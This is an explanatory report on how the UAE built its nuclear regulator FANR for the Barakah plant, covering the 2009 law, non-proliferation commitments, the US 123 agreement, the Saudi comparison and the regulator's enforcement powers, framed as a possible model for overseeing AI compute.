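# How the United Arab Emirates built a nuclear regulator for the Barakah plant, and what it suggests for overseeing AI compute in the Gulf

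## What did the UAE have before 2009, and what did it need?

Barakah is a nuclear power plant on the Gulf coast of Abu Dhabi, the largest of the seven emirates in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Its four South Korean reactors, the first commercial ones in the Arab world, produce about a quarter of the country's electricity, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the United Arab Emirates*. The Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR) licensed the reactors and inspects them. The UAE had no reactors when it created FANR by law in September 2009, and less than three years later FANR allowed construction to begin. Gulf states now import the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and foreign governments want those overseen too. FANR is a local example of how a state with little expertise of its own built an office to oversee an imported technology.

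### What a nuclear regulator does

A nuclear regulator is a public body that decides who may build or run a nuclear plant, and on what conditions. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, the main treaty on the safety of power reactors, requires every member state to have safety rules, licences, inspections and enforcement. To get a licence to build, a company submits a long technical argument that its plant will be safe. The regulator's specialists test the argument, send questions back, and advise whether to grant the licence, attach conditions or refuse. Inspectors then check that the company does what it promised. The company remains responsible for safety throughout, even if an inspector misses a faulty weld.

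Specialists distinguish safety, security and safeguards. Safety means preventing accidents and limiting the harm when one happens. Security means protecting against people with bad intentions, such as thieves, smugglers and saboteurs. Safeguards are the accounting, reporting and inspection by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody, including the government, is diverting nuclear material to weapons. A reactor can be safe and secure and still be a source of plutonium for a government that wants a bomb. Safety and security overlap when an attack creates a reactor-safety problem. This happened in May 2026, when a drone strike set fire to a generator outside Barakah's inner perimeter and one reactor lost its outside power supply, as World Nuclear News reported in *IAEA says Barakah drone-strike response was effective* (2026).

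The Convention requires a country to have its own nuclear regulator, even if it buys its reactors abroad and the seller's regulator has already approved the design. The UAE Government's *1st National Report on Measures Taken by the United Arab Emirates* (2010), submitted under the Convention, quotes the article that requires each state to have a regulatory body with enough authority, competence, money and staff, and to keep it effectively separate from anyone who promotes nuclear energy. There are also practical reasons for a national regulator. A South Korean regulator has no legal power in Abu Dhabi. Barakah's reactors follow the design of Shin-Kori 3 and 4 in South Korea, but the World Nuclear Association notes that they need larger heat exchangers and condensers because the Gulf seawater that cools them is at about 35°C, against 27°C at the Korean site. And approval of a design abroad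 does not show whether a new company, with staff who have never worked together, is ready to run the plant.

The IAEA publishes safety standards, trains people and sends reviewers to states that ask for them. It cannot license a reactor, shut one down or fine an operator, so it cannot take the place of a national regulator. Its safety standards bind a state only so far as the state adopts them. It has more power over safeguards, because states sign agreements that give its inspectors a right to check. Even there, it can report a breach to the United Nations but cannot stop a government by itself.

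In an IAEA peer review, foreign specialists visit a state at its request and compare its arrangements with IAEA standards. The UAE has asked for many. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to the United Arab Emirates* (2011) describes a typical one. FANR first assessed itself with IAEA software and sent the results ahead. Thirteen senior regulators from 12 countries then spent ten days in the UAE in December 2011, along with IAEA staff. They interviewed officials, watched FANR inspectors at work in a medical and an industrial facility, and visited the Barakah site. They finished with recommendations, suggestions and a list of good practices. Such a visit has some value because working regulators are hard to fool about their own field, but the host does not have to pass it like an audit. The host agrees the scope beforehand and decides what to do about the findings.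 Reviews also vary in depth. An earlier IAEA mission, in January 2011, checked how far the UAE had got through the agency's list of milestones for newcomers but did not examine the quality of the work in depth.

### Five regulators and no reactor

The UAE regulated radiation before 2009. A 2002 federal law governed the radioactive sources that hospitals and industrial firms use. It set up a directorate to control these sources and a Radiation Protection Committee to adopt rules and emergency plans, and it required licences for activities such as importing, transporting and storing sources, according to the summary of *Federal Law No. 1 of 2002* (2002) in FAOLEX, a United Nations legal database.

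In June 2006 the radiation department of the Ministry of Energy asked the IAEA to appraise this system. The agency found the legal basis comprehensive, but the law named five regulatory bodies without clearly defining their roles, did not cover the government's own uses of radiation, and needed to clarify the committee's role. Under such an arrangement, each body can assume that another is in charge. A country may manage with that when the worst case is a lost hospital radiation source, but it would be inadequate for a reactor.

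The UAE Government's *Federal Decretal Law No. (6) of 2009* (2009) dealt with the problem by giving FANR the powers of the existing radiation directorate and the committee, along with the directorate's staff, laboratories and equipment. Existing licence holders had 12 months to comply. FANR therefore had to supervise hospitals and factories from the beginning, well before it had a reactor. The IAEA reviewers of 2011 considered the merger an improvement but warned FANR to balance its effort between the reactors and the older radiation work.

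The UAE joined two conventions on nuclear accidents in 1987 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995, and agreed to IAEA safeguards in 2003. It did not join the Convention on Nuclear Safety until 31 July 2009. It still lacked nearly everything specific to reactors, including rules for choosing a site and for designing, building and running a plant, and people able to judge whether an applicant had met those rules. According to the UAE Government, FANR was still working on a first set of 14 regulations in August 2010.

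### Why the government wanted nuclear power

In December 2006, the six states of the Gulf Cooperation Council, including the UAE, announced a joint study of nuclear energy. The UAE also began work on its own nuclear policy that year. It consulted the IAEA and possible supplier countries, and published the policy in April 2008. The government's commitments included forgoing enrichment and reprocessing, the two fuel processes that can also produce material for weapons.

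The argument for reactors rested on a forecast of electricity demand. Government studies put annual peak demand, the most power the country needs at any one moment, at 15,546 megawatts (MW) and expected it to reach 40,858 MW by 2020, as Gulf News reported in *UAE aims for power security*. One of Barakah's reactors produces about 1,400 MW. Gas fuelled most of the country's power stations, but the planners thought it could meet only 20,000 to 25,000 MW of the 2020 demand, according to the Oxford Business Group's *Power boost*. The UAE had large gas reserves, but it was already importing gas from Qatar, and it could not sell whatever it burned at home. Nawah's *United Arab Emirates Peaceful Nuclear Energy Policy*, a summary by the company that now runs Barakah, gives the objections to the other fuels. Oil was expensive and dirty, and coal was dirty and its supply might be interrupted. Renewables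 could provide 6 to 7 percent of the required capacity by 2020. On these figures, gas and renewables together would fall some 13,000 to 18,000 MW short of the forecast peak.

Early plans matched that gap in size. World Nuclear News' *UAE launches nuclear policy to meet energy demand* mentioned 14 proposed plants with a total capacity of 20,000 MW by 2020. The UAE later ordered four reactors totaling 5,600 MW.

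The forecast was probably too high. MEED's *Demand for electricity soars in Abu Dhabi* shows that peak demand in 2008 was 14,385 MW, already below the planners' starting figure, and that it grew by 7 percent the next year rather than the expected 9. In 2023 the country generated 168 terawatt-hours, an average of about 19,000 MW, so a peak of 40,000 MW would have been more than twice the average. The IAEA's reviewers praised the UAE for a firm analysis of future demand, but they were experts in safety, not in electricity markets. Whether the forecast was too high hardly matters for the regulator, because the UAE would have needed one as much for a single reactor as for fourteen.

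### Who owns whom

FANR is a federal body, while the Emirates Nuclear Energy Company (ENEC, until recently "Corporation"), which owns Barakah, belongs to the emirate of Abu Dhabi. Abu Dhabi's Executive Affairs Authority, an office of the emirate's government, led the early programme and, in the UAE Government's word, was "incubating" both bodies before either legally existed. This arrangement fit poorly with the treaty's demand for separation, but separate laws in late 2009 made them distinct organisations.

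The Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO) led the consortium that designed and built the plant, under a contract worth about $20.4 billion. KEPCO also owns 18 percent of Nawah Energy Company, which it set up with ENEC in 2016 to run and maintain the reactors. ENEC owns the other 82 percent. The two companies own Barakah One, which manages the project's finances, in the same proportions. FANR therefore regulates a plant in which both an emirate of its own federation and a foreign supplier have a financial stake.

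### From the policy to the fourth reactor

The IAEA's 2011 review gives most of the dates up to the end of 2010. Nuclear Engineering International and Emirates 24/7's *Two more nuclear power reactors for UAE* reported when FANR's board voted on the construction licences. The start-up dates come from the American Nuclear Society's *UAE's Barakah-1 achieves first criticality* and from the World Nuclear Association's country profile and its entries for *Barakah 2*, *Barakah 3* and *Barakah 4*. A reactor starts up when it first sustains a chain reaction. It then joins the grid, and enters commercial operation after months of tests.

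| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2008 | The government publishes its nuclear policy |
| 10 September 2009 | The president signs the nuclear law |
| 23 September 2009 | Official date of issue of the law, which creates FANR |
| December 2009 | Abu Dhabi formally establishes ENEC |
| 27 December 2009 | ENEC announces its choice of the KEPCO consortium |
| 28 February 2010 | FANR licenses ENEC to select a site |
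| 8 July 2010 | FANR licenses site preparation and limited construction |
| 27 December 2010 | ENEC applies to build units 1 and 2 |
| 17 July 2012 | FANR licenses construction of units 1 and 2 |
| 18 July 2012 | ENEC pours the first concrete for unit 1 |
| 15 April 2013 | Construction of unit 2 starts |
| 15 September 2014 | FANR licenses construction of units 3 and 4 |
| 24 September 2014 | Construction of unit 3 starts |
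| March 2015 | ENEC applies to operate units 1 and 2 |
| 30 July 2015 | Construction of unit 4 starts |
| February 2020 | FANR licenses unit 1 to operate |
| August 2020 | Unit 1 starts up (1 August) and joins the grid (19 August) |
| March 2021 | FANR licenses unit 2 to operate |
| April 2021 | Unit 1 enters commercial operation |
| August–September 2021 | Unit 2 starts up (27 August) and joins the grid (14 September) |
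| 24 March 2022 | Unit 2 enters commercial operation |
| June 2022 | FANR licenses unit 3 to operate |
| September–October 2022 | Unit 3 starts up (22 September) and joins the grid (8 October) |
| 24 February 2023 | Unit 3 enters commercial operation |
| November 2023 | FANR licenses unit 4 to operate |
| March 2024 | Unit 4 starts up (1 March) and joins the grid (23 March) |
| September 2024 | Unit 4 enters commercial operation |

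Accounts of some of these dates differ by a few days or weeks. For example, *UAE Nuclear Operator Starts Pouring Concrete for the First Two Reactors* (UAE Mission to the IAEA, 2012) dates the first concrete to 18 July 2012, while the World Nuclear Association gives 19 July. The UAE Government dates ENEC's founding law to 20 December 2009, while the IAEA gives 23 December.

The official text of the law that created FANR is dated 10 September 2009, though several accounts place the regulator's creation in early October. World Nuclear News' *UAE adopts nuclear law* gives 4 October as the day the president signed the law, but that was the day the state news agency announced it. A leaked cable from the US Embassy in Abu Dhabi, *UAE Nuclear Law Passed; Nuclear Regulator Created* (2009), reports that American diplomats noticed the September date in the Arabic version. William Travers, FANR's first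 director general, told them that the government had timed the release to precede a hearing in Washington on 7 October about the US-UAE nuclear cooperation agreement.

The law was to take effect the day after its publication in the Official Gazette. The UAE Government says it took effect on 24 September, which fits a gazette dated 23 September. But the diplomats, writing on 6 October, still expected publication in the coming days, so the gazette may have come out in October under a September date. The IAEA uses 23 September, and that is the best date to count from.

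FANR issued the construction licence for its first reactors two years and ten months after the law, but work on the regulator had started earlier. When the government announced the law, The National's *New law sets UAE's nuclear age in motion* described the regulator as having been "under formation for the past year". The time from the first preparations to the first construction licence was closer to four years.

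## What did the UAE promise in return for nuclear technology?

Countries that export reactors and nuclear fuel attach conditions to the sale, much as the United States now does with advanced AI chips. The UAE made most of its promises before choosing a supplier. Officials spent six months preparing their April 2008 nuclear policy, according to MEED's *UAE unveils nuclear white paper* (2008). They consulted eight governments, including the United States, France, Russia, China and South Korea, which later won the order.

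### The policy of April 2008

ENEC's *The UAE Nuclear Energy Policy* lists six general commitments. The government undertook:

- to be fully open about how the programme operates
- to meet the highest standards of non-proliferation
- to meet the highest standards of safety and security
- to work directly with the IAEA and follow its standards
- to choose responsible countries and suitable experts as partners
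- to make the programme sustainable over the long term

Most of these promises, such as meeting the "highest standards", are too vague for anyone to say when the government has broken them. But the policy also contained specific commitments that an outsider could check. The government said it would join the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which it did in 2009, and a companion treaty on used fuel and radioactive waste. It would accept the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors more information and wider access. It would follow the export rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, 48 states that sell nuclear technology. If it built a plant, it would join the international conventions on compensation for nuclear accidents. It also made an independent safety body, which became FANR, one of its main objectives.

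The promise that mattered most abroad was to give up enrichment and reprocessing. ENEC treats this as part of the non-proliferation commitment. American officials counted it separately, as one of seven commitments, in an assessment they sent to Congress the next year, which appears in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation* (2009).

### Why these two processes matter

Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent uranium-235, the form that splits easily. Fuel for a reactor like Barakah's needs up to about 5 percent, and weapons designers prefer about 90 percent. The same centrifuges can produce both. The Arms Control Association (2026), an American group that favours strict controls, notes that enriching uranium to 20 percent takes most of the work needed to reach 90 percent. Centrifuges also fit into small or underground buildings, which makes a secret plant hard to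 find.

Reprocessing is the chemical separation of plutonium from used fuel. All used power-reactor fuel contains plutonium, but it is mixed with highly radioactive material and must be separated before anyone can make a weapon from it. A country that has reactors but neither enrichment nor reprocessing must buy its fuel abroad and find somewhere to put the used fuel, and it is also several difficult steps further from building a bomb.

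### Three layers of the same promise

The UAE made the promise first as policy, then in its own law, and finally in a treaty with the United States.

The government stated in the policy that the UAE "will not seek to develop domestic capabilities" in enrichment or reprocessing. It would instead seek long-term contracts for fuel and, if available, for the disposal of used fuel. It repeated the commitment in a memorandum with the United States, which the two foreign ministers signed in Bahrain on 21 April 2008, just after the policy came out (UAE Embassy, *United Arab Emirates-US Memorandum of Understanding on Cooperation*, 2008). This layer of the promise is the easiest to undo, because the cabinet that endorsed the policy could adopt another one and damage only its reputation.

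The nuclear law of September 2009 prohibits anyone from developing, building or operating an enrichment or reprocessing plant in the UAE. Unlike a policy, the law binds companies and the regulator, so FANR would have no power to license a centrifuge plant if ENEC applied to build one. But the UAE can amend its own laws without asking any foreign government, so the law protects against a company or an ambitious agency more than against the country's leaders changing their minds.

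The treaty is much harder to undo, because only the two governments together can change its wording. Under Article 7 of the agreement with Washington, the UAE "shall not possess sensitive nuclear facilities within its territory". These include plants for enrichment, reprocessing, producing heavy water or making fuel that contains plutonium. Article 7 also bans other activities "relating to" enrichment or reprocessing, so it would cover a research laboratory as well as a factory.

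The ban applies only within the UAE's territory, so it would not stop the UAE from buying a share of an enrichment plant in another country. The UAE also kept its legal right to enrich. The agreement preserves both countries' rights under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows enrichment under IAEA safeguards, and it calls the UAE's decision to forgo enrichment voluntary. An enrichment plant in Abu Dhabi that was open to inspectors would therefore break UAE law and its agreement with the United States, but not the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

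### The 123 agreement

American companies can export reactors, reactor fuel and major components only to countries that have an agreement under section 123 of the U.S. Atomic Energy Act. The UAE needed one even though it bought Korean reactors, because the Korean design was developed from an American one and American firms supplied some of the parts.

The Act sets nine non-proliferation conditions for such agreements, including IAEA safeguards on all of the partner's nuclear activities, a ban on military use, and American consent before the partner enriches or reprocesses material with an American connection. A country could still enrich without American consent if it bought its uranium and centrifuges from non-American suppliers. Article 7 closes this gap because it applies to all uranium in the UAE, wherever it came from. American officials told the president that no partner had accepted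 such an obligation before.

The first version of the agreement had no such article. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice signed that version on 15 January 2009, five days before the Bush administration left office. The two governments then reopened the text, mainly to add an explicit ban. They signed the new version on 21 May, and President Obama sent it to Congress the same day. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation*, the congressional review period ended on 17 October, the UAE cabinet approved the agreement on 26 October, and it entered into force on 17 December, when the governments exchanged diplomatic notes. ENEC announced its choice of the KEPCO consortium ten days later.

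If the UAE broke Article 7, the United States could stop all cooperation under the agreement and end it on 90 days' notice. It could also demand the return of the material and equipment it had supplied, along with any plutonium produced with them, but would have to pay fair market value. Before acting, it would have to consider whether the breach was deliberate and, if not, try to give the UAE a reasonable time to fix it.

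Washington may choose not to use these rights. It is unlikely that anyone would remove pumps from a working reactor and ship them to America, so the real threat is the loss of American fuel, spare parts and services. How much that would hurt depends on whether other suppliers, especially South Korea, kept selling.

The agreement runs for 30 years, until December 2039, when Barakah's newest reactor will have been in commercial service for only 15 years. Article 7's ban and the other main controls continue after that for as long as material or equipment covered by the agreement remains in the UAE, unless both governments agree that it no longer has any nuclear use. A reactor with American parts could therefore keep the ban in force for decades.

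In return, the United States gave the UAE access to its technology and agreed to try to ensure a reliable supply of fuel. It also promised not to seek commercial advantage by withholding its consent. At the UAE's request, it agreed in advance that the UAE could send used fuel to France or the United Kingdom for storage or reprocessing, if those countries were willing. Any plutonium recovered there could return to the UAE only with further American agreement. The United States saw a benefit in moving used fuel out of the Middle East to countries with more experience of guarding it. It kept a right to insist, in exceptional circumstances, that plutonium and enriched uranium leave the UAE.

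### The clause about the neighbours

The UAE also didn't want to accept strict terms and then see a neighbour get easier ones. In an agreed minute, a formal annex to the treaty, the United States therefore confirms that its terms for the UAE will be "no less favorable in scope and effect" than those it gives any other Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons. The model for this commitment was a 1981 American agreement with Egypt.

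If another state gets better terms, the UAE can ask Washington for full details, which Washington must provide as far as its laws and its agreements with the other state allow. The UAE can then ask for consultations on "the possibility of amending" the agreement to restore equality.

The minute requires the United States to hold talks, but it does not automatically release the UAE from any obligation, because the main text allows amendments only if both governments agree. Either government can already request a review at any time, for reasons that include regional developments. The minute adds Washington's written confirmation of equal treatment, which the UAE can cite when it argues for a change. An American negotiator could still refuse to amend Article 7, but would have to explain why equal treatment no longer applied.

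### What the Additional Protocol added

The UAE signed a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA on 15 December 2002, and it entered into force on 9 October 2003. Such an agreement puts all of a country's nuclear material under safeguards.

The safeguards agreement required little in practice at first, because the UAE had also signed a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the detailed rules for countries with almost no nuclear material. The UAE's protocol followed an old standard text, and by 2009 the country had not accepted the revised version that the IAEA approved in 2005. The protocol made sense for a country with no reactors and no enriched uranium or plutonium, but it would lapse once the UAE had more than one kilogram of such material, and a power reactor needs tonnes of fuel. The United States did not want to wait for the fuel, so under the agreed minute the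 UAE had to end the protocol before the United States would license any exports under the two countries' nuclear agreement.

Even in full operation, a comprehensive safeguards agreement works best on material that a government has declared. Inspectors normally go only where there is nuclear material. In the early 1990s, it emerged that Iraq and North Korea had both pursued weapons work out of inspectors' sight, and the IAEA finalised the Additional Protocol in 1997 in response. The protocol is voluntary, but the Arms Control Association counts 144 states that have ratified one.

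A state with a Protocol must also tell the IAEA about research on the fuel cycle, uranium mines, factories that make equipment such as centrifuges, and relevant imports and exports, even where no nuclear material is present. If a workshop in Dubai made centrifuge parts but never handled uranium, routine inspections under the 2003 agreement alone would not cover it. The UAE would have to declare the workshop under the Protocol, and inspectors could visit.

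The Protocol also gives inspectors wider access. They can go to any building on a nuclear site at short notice, usually 24 hours, or two hours if they are already on the site. They can ask to visit undeclared places to resolve a question or an inconsistency. They can also collect environmental samples, such as dust wiped from a surface, which can reveal enrichment because it leaves traces that are very hard to clean away. But a state may shield commercial secrets during a visit, and no number of samples can prove that a large country has no hidden plant. The IAEA claims only that the Protocol lets it give much greater assurance.

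The IAEA's Board of Governors approved the UAE's Additional Protocol on 3 March 2009, and the two sides signed it the following month, as the UAE Embassy's *UAE and IAEA sign Additional Protocol to Safeguards Agreement* announced. It entered into force in December 2010. The Americans had made this a condition of exports, as with the small quantities protocol, and they had never written such a condition into a nuclear cooperation agreement before.

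### Is it a "gold standard"?

The UAE was among the first to call its nuclear agreement with the United States a "gold standard". On the day of the signing in May 2009, its government described a "new global gold standard" in the UAE Embassy's *President Obama advances US-UAE Bilateral Nuclear Energy Agreement* (2009). A country profile hosted by the IAEA (2013) attributes the description to officials, non-proliferation advocates and energy experts around the world. A UAE Embassy fact sheet (2025) still used the phrase. In Washington, it now refers more specifically to an agreement in which the partner permanently gives up enrichment and reprocessing. Members of Congress often include the Additional Protocol in the definition as well.

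The UAE's agreement almost meets that definition. Its terms were stricter than those of any earlier American agreement, and they are legally binding on the UAE. But "permanently" is slightly too strong, because of the equal-terms minute and because Article 7 depends on American items staying in the country.

The label also covers only non-proliferation, not whether the UAE could run or regulate a reactor safely. Dale Klein, then chairman of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, supported the agreement in a letter to the president in March 2009, but noted that the UAE was at an early stage in building its legal, regulatory and technical arrangements. He added that the commission would still have to satisfy itself before licensing any export.

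The UAE's restraint seems to have helped it get nuclear technology quickly. It went from a published policy to an American agreement in force in 20 months, and it chose its reactors before the end of the year the agreement took effect. Saudi Arabia talked to Washington for more than a decade, and the Arms Control Association attributes the earlier failures to its refusal to give up enrichment and reprocessing or to accept the Additional Protocol. But the two countries also differed in other ways. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that Saudi Arabia would build a bomb if Iran did, which would slow any nuclear negotiation. The UAE also had an export-control law with a list of nuclear items by 2007, whereas the American assessment of Saudi Arabia in 2026 found that the kingdom still lacked comprehensive export controls.

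Sceptics can reply that the UAE gave up something it neither had nor wanted. American officials wrote in 2009 that it had virtually no nuclear science or technology base. It had no fuel industry to close or enrichment engineers to dismiss. A country with four reactors can buy fuel on the world market, and the advance consent on used fuel eased one of the few practical drawbacks.

Both accounts can be true. The promise was a good thing to trade because it asked little of the UAE and mattered a great deal to the United States. Part of its value in 2008 was that the UAE made it without waiting for a long negotiation. The promise may become more of a burden, though, because the UAE still has to find a place for its used fuel, and whether it can send the fuel to France or Britain depends on those countries' laws and policies. The UAE also gave up leverage that its larger neighbour kept.

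Few countries have followed the standard the UAE set, although President Obama told Congress that the agreement could serve as a model for the region. Taiwan, which relies on the United States for its security, accepted a binding ban in an agreement that took effect in 2014. Vietnam's agreement of the same year only states an intention to rely on the international fuel market. South Korea's agreement lets it enrich uranium to below 20 percent if a joint commission approves. The Trump administration dropped the long-standing American objection to Korean enrichment in November 2025, and the two governments are now negotiating the scope of a Korean programme. The Additional Protocol has spread much further, but the UAE deserves little of the credit because American pressure for it predates the UAE's agreement.

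### The Saudi agreement of 2026

Saudi Arabia, the most important test of the gold standard in the Gulf, has not followed the UAE. On 22 July 2026, the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) announced a 123 agreement and a separate safeguards agreement between the two countries. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* notes that the administration had already told Congress in November 2025 that the deal would not meet the gold standard.

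Saudi Arabia cannot start enriching until the two governments complete a two-year joint study and then agree in writing. A plant that used American technology could enrich to 5 percent, and the limit could rise to 20 percent after a further study. Press reports describe a "black box" plant, which Americans would build and run without giving Saudi staff access to the centrifuges. The published text contains no such terms, though two confidential letters that accompany the agreement may. The Wall Street Journal has reported that if the study concludes against an American-built plant, Saudi Arabia could pursue enrichment by itself or with another supplier after ten years.

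Saudi Arabia has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement since 2009 and gave up its small quantities protocol in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation*. It has not accepted the Additional Protocol. The new safeguards agreement includes some of the Protocol's tools, such as environmental sampling and visits at 24 hours' notice, but only for "covered sites", where work under the American agreement takes place. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that is hawkish on proliferation, objects that inspectors would have no access to undeclared sites, where a secret programme would be. The Arms Control Association reads the text the same way.

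| | UAE agreement (in force since 2009) | Saudi agreement (signed in 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Prohibited anywhere in the country | Possible after a joint study and written consent |
| Reprocessing | Prohibited anywhere in the country | No commitment to forgo it |
| Additional Protocol | Condition of American exports | No requirement |
| Extra IAEA access | Declared sites, and undeclared ones on request | Covered sites |
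| Term | 30 years | 30 years |

Supporters argue that Saudi Arabia would otherwise turn to Russia or China, which would ask for less. This argument has some force for reactors but less for enrichment, because neither country has so far supplied Saudi Arabia with that technology. Both also belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose guidelines generally call for the Additional Protocol, or an equivalent regional arrangement, before a sale of enrichment technology. But the guidelines are not binding, and an American exception would make them easier for others to ignore.

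The U.S.-Saudi agreement was not yet in force in early December 2026. In October, Senators Merkley and Markey announced a joint resolution to block it (Office of Senator Jeff Merkley, *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026). On 1 December the sponsors expected a vote within days and called the pact "a starting gun for a nuclear arms race" (Zengerle, *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*, 2026). The Associated Press reported that the vote would be on 8 December, that the Republican-controlled House was unlikely to take up the resolution, and that President Trump would probably veto it if it passed (WGAU, *Senate vote will test support for Trump’s nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia*, 2026).

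Opinion on the gold standard has shifted. For example, Jim Risch, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said in November 2025 that any Saudi agreement should meet it, but a year later he was urging colleagues to support one that does not.

Unless Congress overrides a veto, the agreement could take effect from 14 December, but the two governments must first exchange diplomatic notes. The Trump administration insists that Saudi Arabia must also join the Abraham Accords and recognise Israel, although the agreement does not contain that condition. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), an analysis from a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, says the new Congress could make the agreement difficult to carry out.

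If it does take effect, the UAE will have a strong argument that its neighbour has better terms. Nothing made public by early December showed that the UAE had invoked the minute, though it could request the details privately. In September, the Arms Control Association treated renegotiation as a possibility. The UAE has reasons to hesitate, since it still advertises the gold standard, and enrichment for four reactors would be an expensive way to replace fuel it can buy. But even if it does not want centrifuges, it may dislike being the only government under a ban, and could use the minute to ask for something else, such as help with used fuel. To gain the right to enrich, it would need American consent to amend Article 7 and would have to repeal the ban in its own law. IAEA inspectors would still keep their wider access, because the Additional Protocol is a separate agreement.

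## What powers did the law give the regulator, and how independent is it?

The 2009 law that banned enrichment also gave FANR nearly all of its powers. The government sent a draft to the IAEA, France, South Korea, Russia and the United States, and took their comments into account, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Report* (2011). This was sensible, because the UAE had never regulated a reactor and could not easily tell which powers the regulator would need a decade later. The final law has 72 articles and leaves most of the technical rules to regulations that FANR's board issues.

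### Licences

Under Article 23 of the United Arab Emirates' *Federal Law by Decree No. 6 of 2009* (2009), nobody may carry out a "regulated activity" without a licence from FANR. Article 6 makes FANR the only body that can issue, change, suspend or revoke these licences. Article 25 lists the regulated activities. For a reactor, they run from choosing the site to dismantling the plant. They also include possessing, importing, transporting and storing radioactive material. FANR can add further activities by regulation.

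The law also applies in the UAE's free zones (Article 3), which are business districts with their own commercial rules. Otherwise, an importer of radioactive sources might have registered in one to avoid the regulator.

An applicant must submit detailed evidence of safety, and FANR must record its reasons for granting, restricting or refusing a licence (Article 28). A licence to operate a reactor can last up to 60 years (Article 26). Licence holders still need permits from other authorities for matters outside FANR's field (Article 30). Barakah, for example, has two licences from the Environment Agency – Abu Dhabi, according to the UAE's *Fourth National Report on Compliance with the Obligations of the Joint Convention* (2020).

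Article 38 requires FANR to consider the views of stakeholders and experts, as well as international standards such as the IAEA's, when it writes regulations. It doesn't require FANR to follow those standards. The IAEA's reviewers still counted the article as a good practice. The article gave a new regulator tested rules to start from, and outsiders can compare FANR's own rules with the international standards.

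### Inspections and information

FANR's inspectors can enter nuclear sites and facilities "at any time" (Article 5), and Article 35 requires both announced and unannounced inspections. FANR decides which enforcement steps an inspector may take on the spot (Article 37).

The operator must give FANR any information FANR considers necessary, including proprietary information and information about suppliers (Article 29). This matters at Barakah because foreign companies designed the plant and made many of its parts. Suppose a manufacturer in South Korea regards a valve's test results as a trade secret. FANR has no legal power over the manufacturer there, but it can demand the results from the operator, which must obtain them or risk breaking the law. The operator therefore has a good reason to write access to test data into its purchase contracts.

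The operator also remains responsible for regulated work that it hires another company to do, and it must show FANR the relevant terms of the contract (Article 34).

### Enforcement and fines

FANR can issue written warnings, order corrections, impose fines and revoke licences. If an operator misses a deadline to fix a safety or security problem, FANR can do the work itself or hire someone else to do it, then bill the operator, who cannot dispute the charge (Article 36). Taking over the work is realistic for an abandoned radioactive source in a warehouse, but much less so for a reactor.

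If there is evidence that safety has deteriorated, FANR must order the operator to cut back its activities (Article 37). The board can suspend or revoke a licence after persistent disobedience, a release of radioactive material caused by a fault or damage, or a serious violation that creates an imminent radiation hazard (Article 31). It can also do so after any other event it considers a danger to nuclear safety, which gives it wide discretion. But the country depends on Barakah's electricity, so revoking the plant's licences would cause a national problem, which makes the milder measures more important.

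The board can impose fines only under rules that the Cabinet has endorsed (Article 11). The UAE Cabinet's *Cabinet Resolution No 27 of 2015* (2015) provided such rules in August 2015, three years after construction of the first reactor began. It covers 26 violations, with fines for individuals as well as companies. The Cabinet issued a newer list ten years later. The UAE Cabinet's *The Schedule Annexed to Cabinet Resolution No. (131) of 2025* (2025) includes these fines for general violations:

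- AED 500 (about $136) for failing to register a radiation source
- AED 2,500 for failing to display a licence where customers can see it
- AED 10,000 (about $2,700) a month for carrying out a regulated activity in breach of the licence conditions

Fines of this size might worry a dental clinic, but they would mean little to a company that runs four reactors.

The UAE reported in 2020 that no licence holder had yet required significant enforcement action. The country's first reactor had only just started, so this record mainly covers FANR's dealings with hospitals, industrial firms and a construction site. It could reflect either careful licence holders or a lenient regulator.

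### Criminal penalties

The law also creates criminal offences. The Minister of Justice can authorise FANR employees to act as judicial police, who can formally record violations and gather evidence of them (Article 65).

| Offence | Article | Prison | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating a nuclear facility without a licence | 60 | Up to 1 year | AED 1 million to 10 million |
| Unlicensed work with radiation sources | 61 | None | AED 500,000 |
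| Any unlicensed regulated activity, intentional breaches, false information, destroying documents, or disclosures that weaken physical security | 62 | Up to 1 year | AED 500,000 to 50 million |
| Stealing nuclear material, threatening to use it, or handling it illegally in a way likely to kill or injure | 63 | "Temporary" imprisonment, a longer term for serious crimes | AED 2 million to 50 million |

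If an article provides for both prison and a fine, a court can impose either or both. The penalties double for repeat offenders (Article 64).

The law's penalties are inconsistent. Operating a reactor is a regulated activity, so someone who did it without a licence would face a maximum fine of AED 10 million under Article 60 but AED 50 million under Article 62. The English versions of Article 62 also differ. One covers only intentional violations, while the version on the UAE Government's legislation portal adds negligence, so a technician who skips a test by mistake could be punished under the second but not the first.

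Even the highest fine, about $13.6 million, is less than a thousandth of the plant's price. The prison terms are probably a stronger deterrent because managers face them personally.

### Who controls FANR?

FANR's foreign specialists can advise on a licence, but only the board can grant one. The director general reviews each application, makes a recommendation and normally attends board meetings, but has no vote. The board consists of a chairman, a deputy and at least five other members, all UAE nationals (Article 10). The Cabinet appoints them for renewable three-year terms. Members may not take part in any regulated activity or have a personal interest that conflicts with FANR's.

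This arrangement left the final decision to Emiratis, whose country would bear the consequences of an accident. But few Emiratis had any experience of reactor safety in 2009, so the first board must have relied heavily on its staff's advice.

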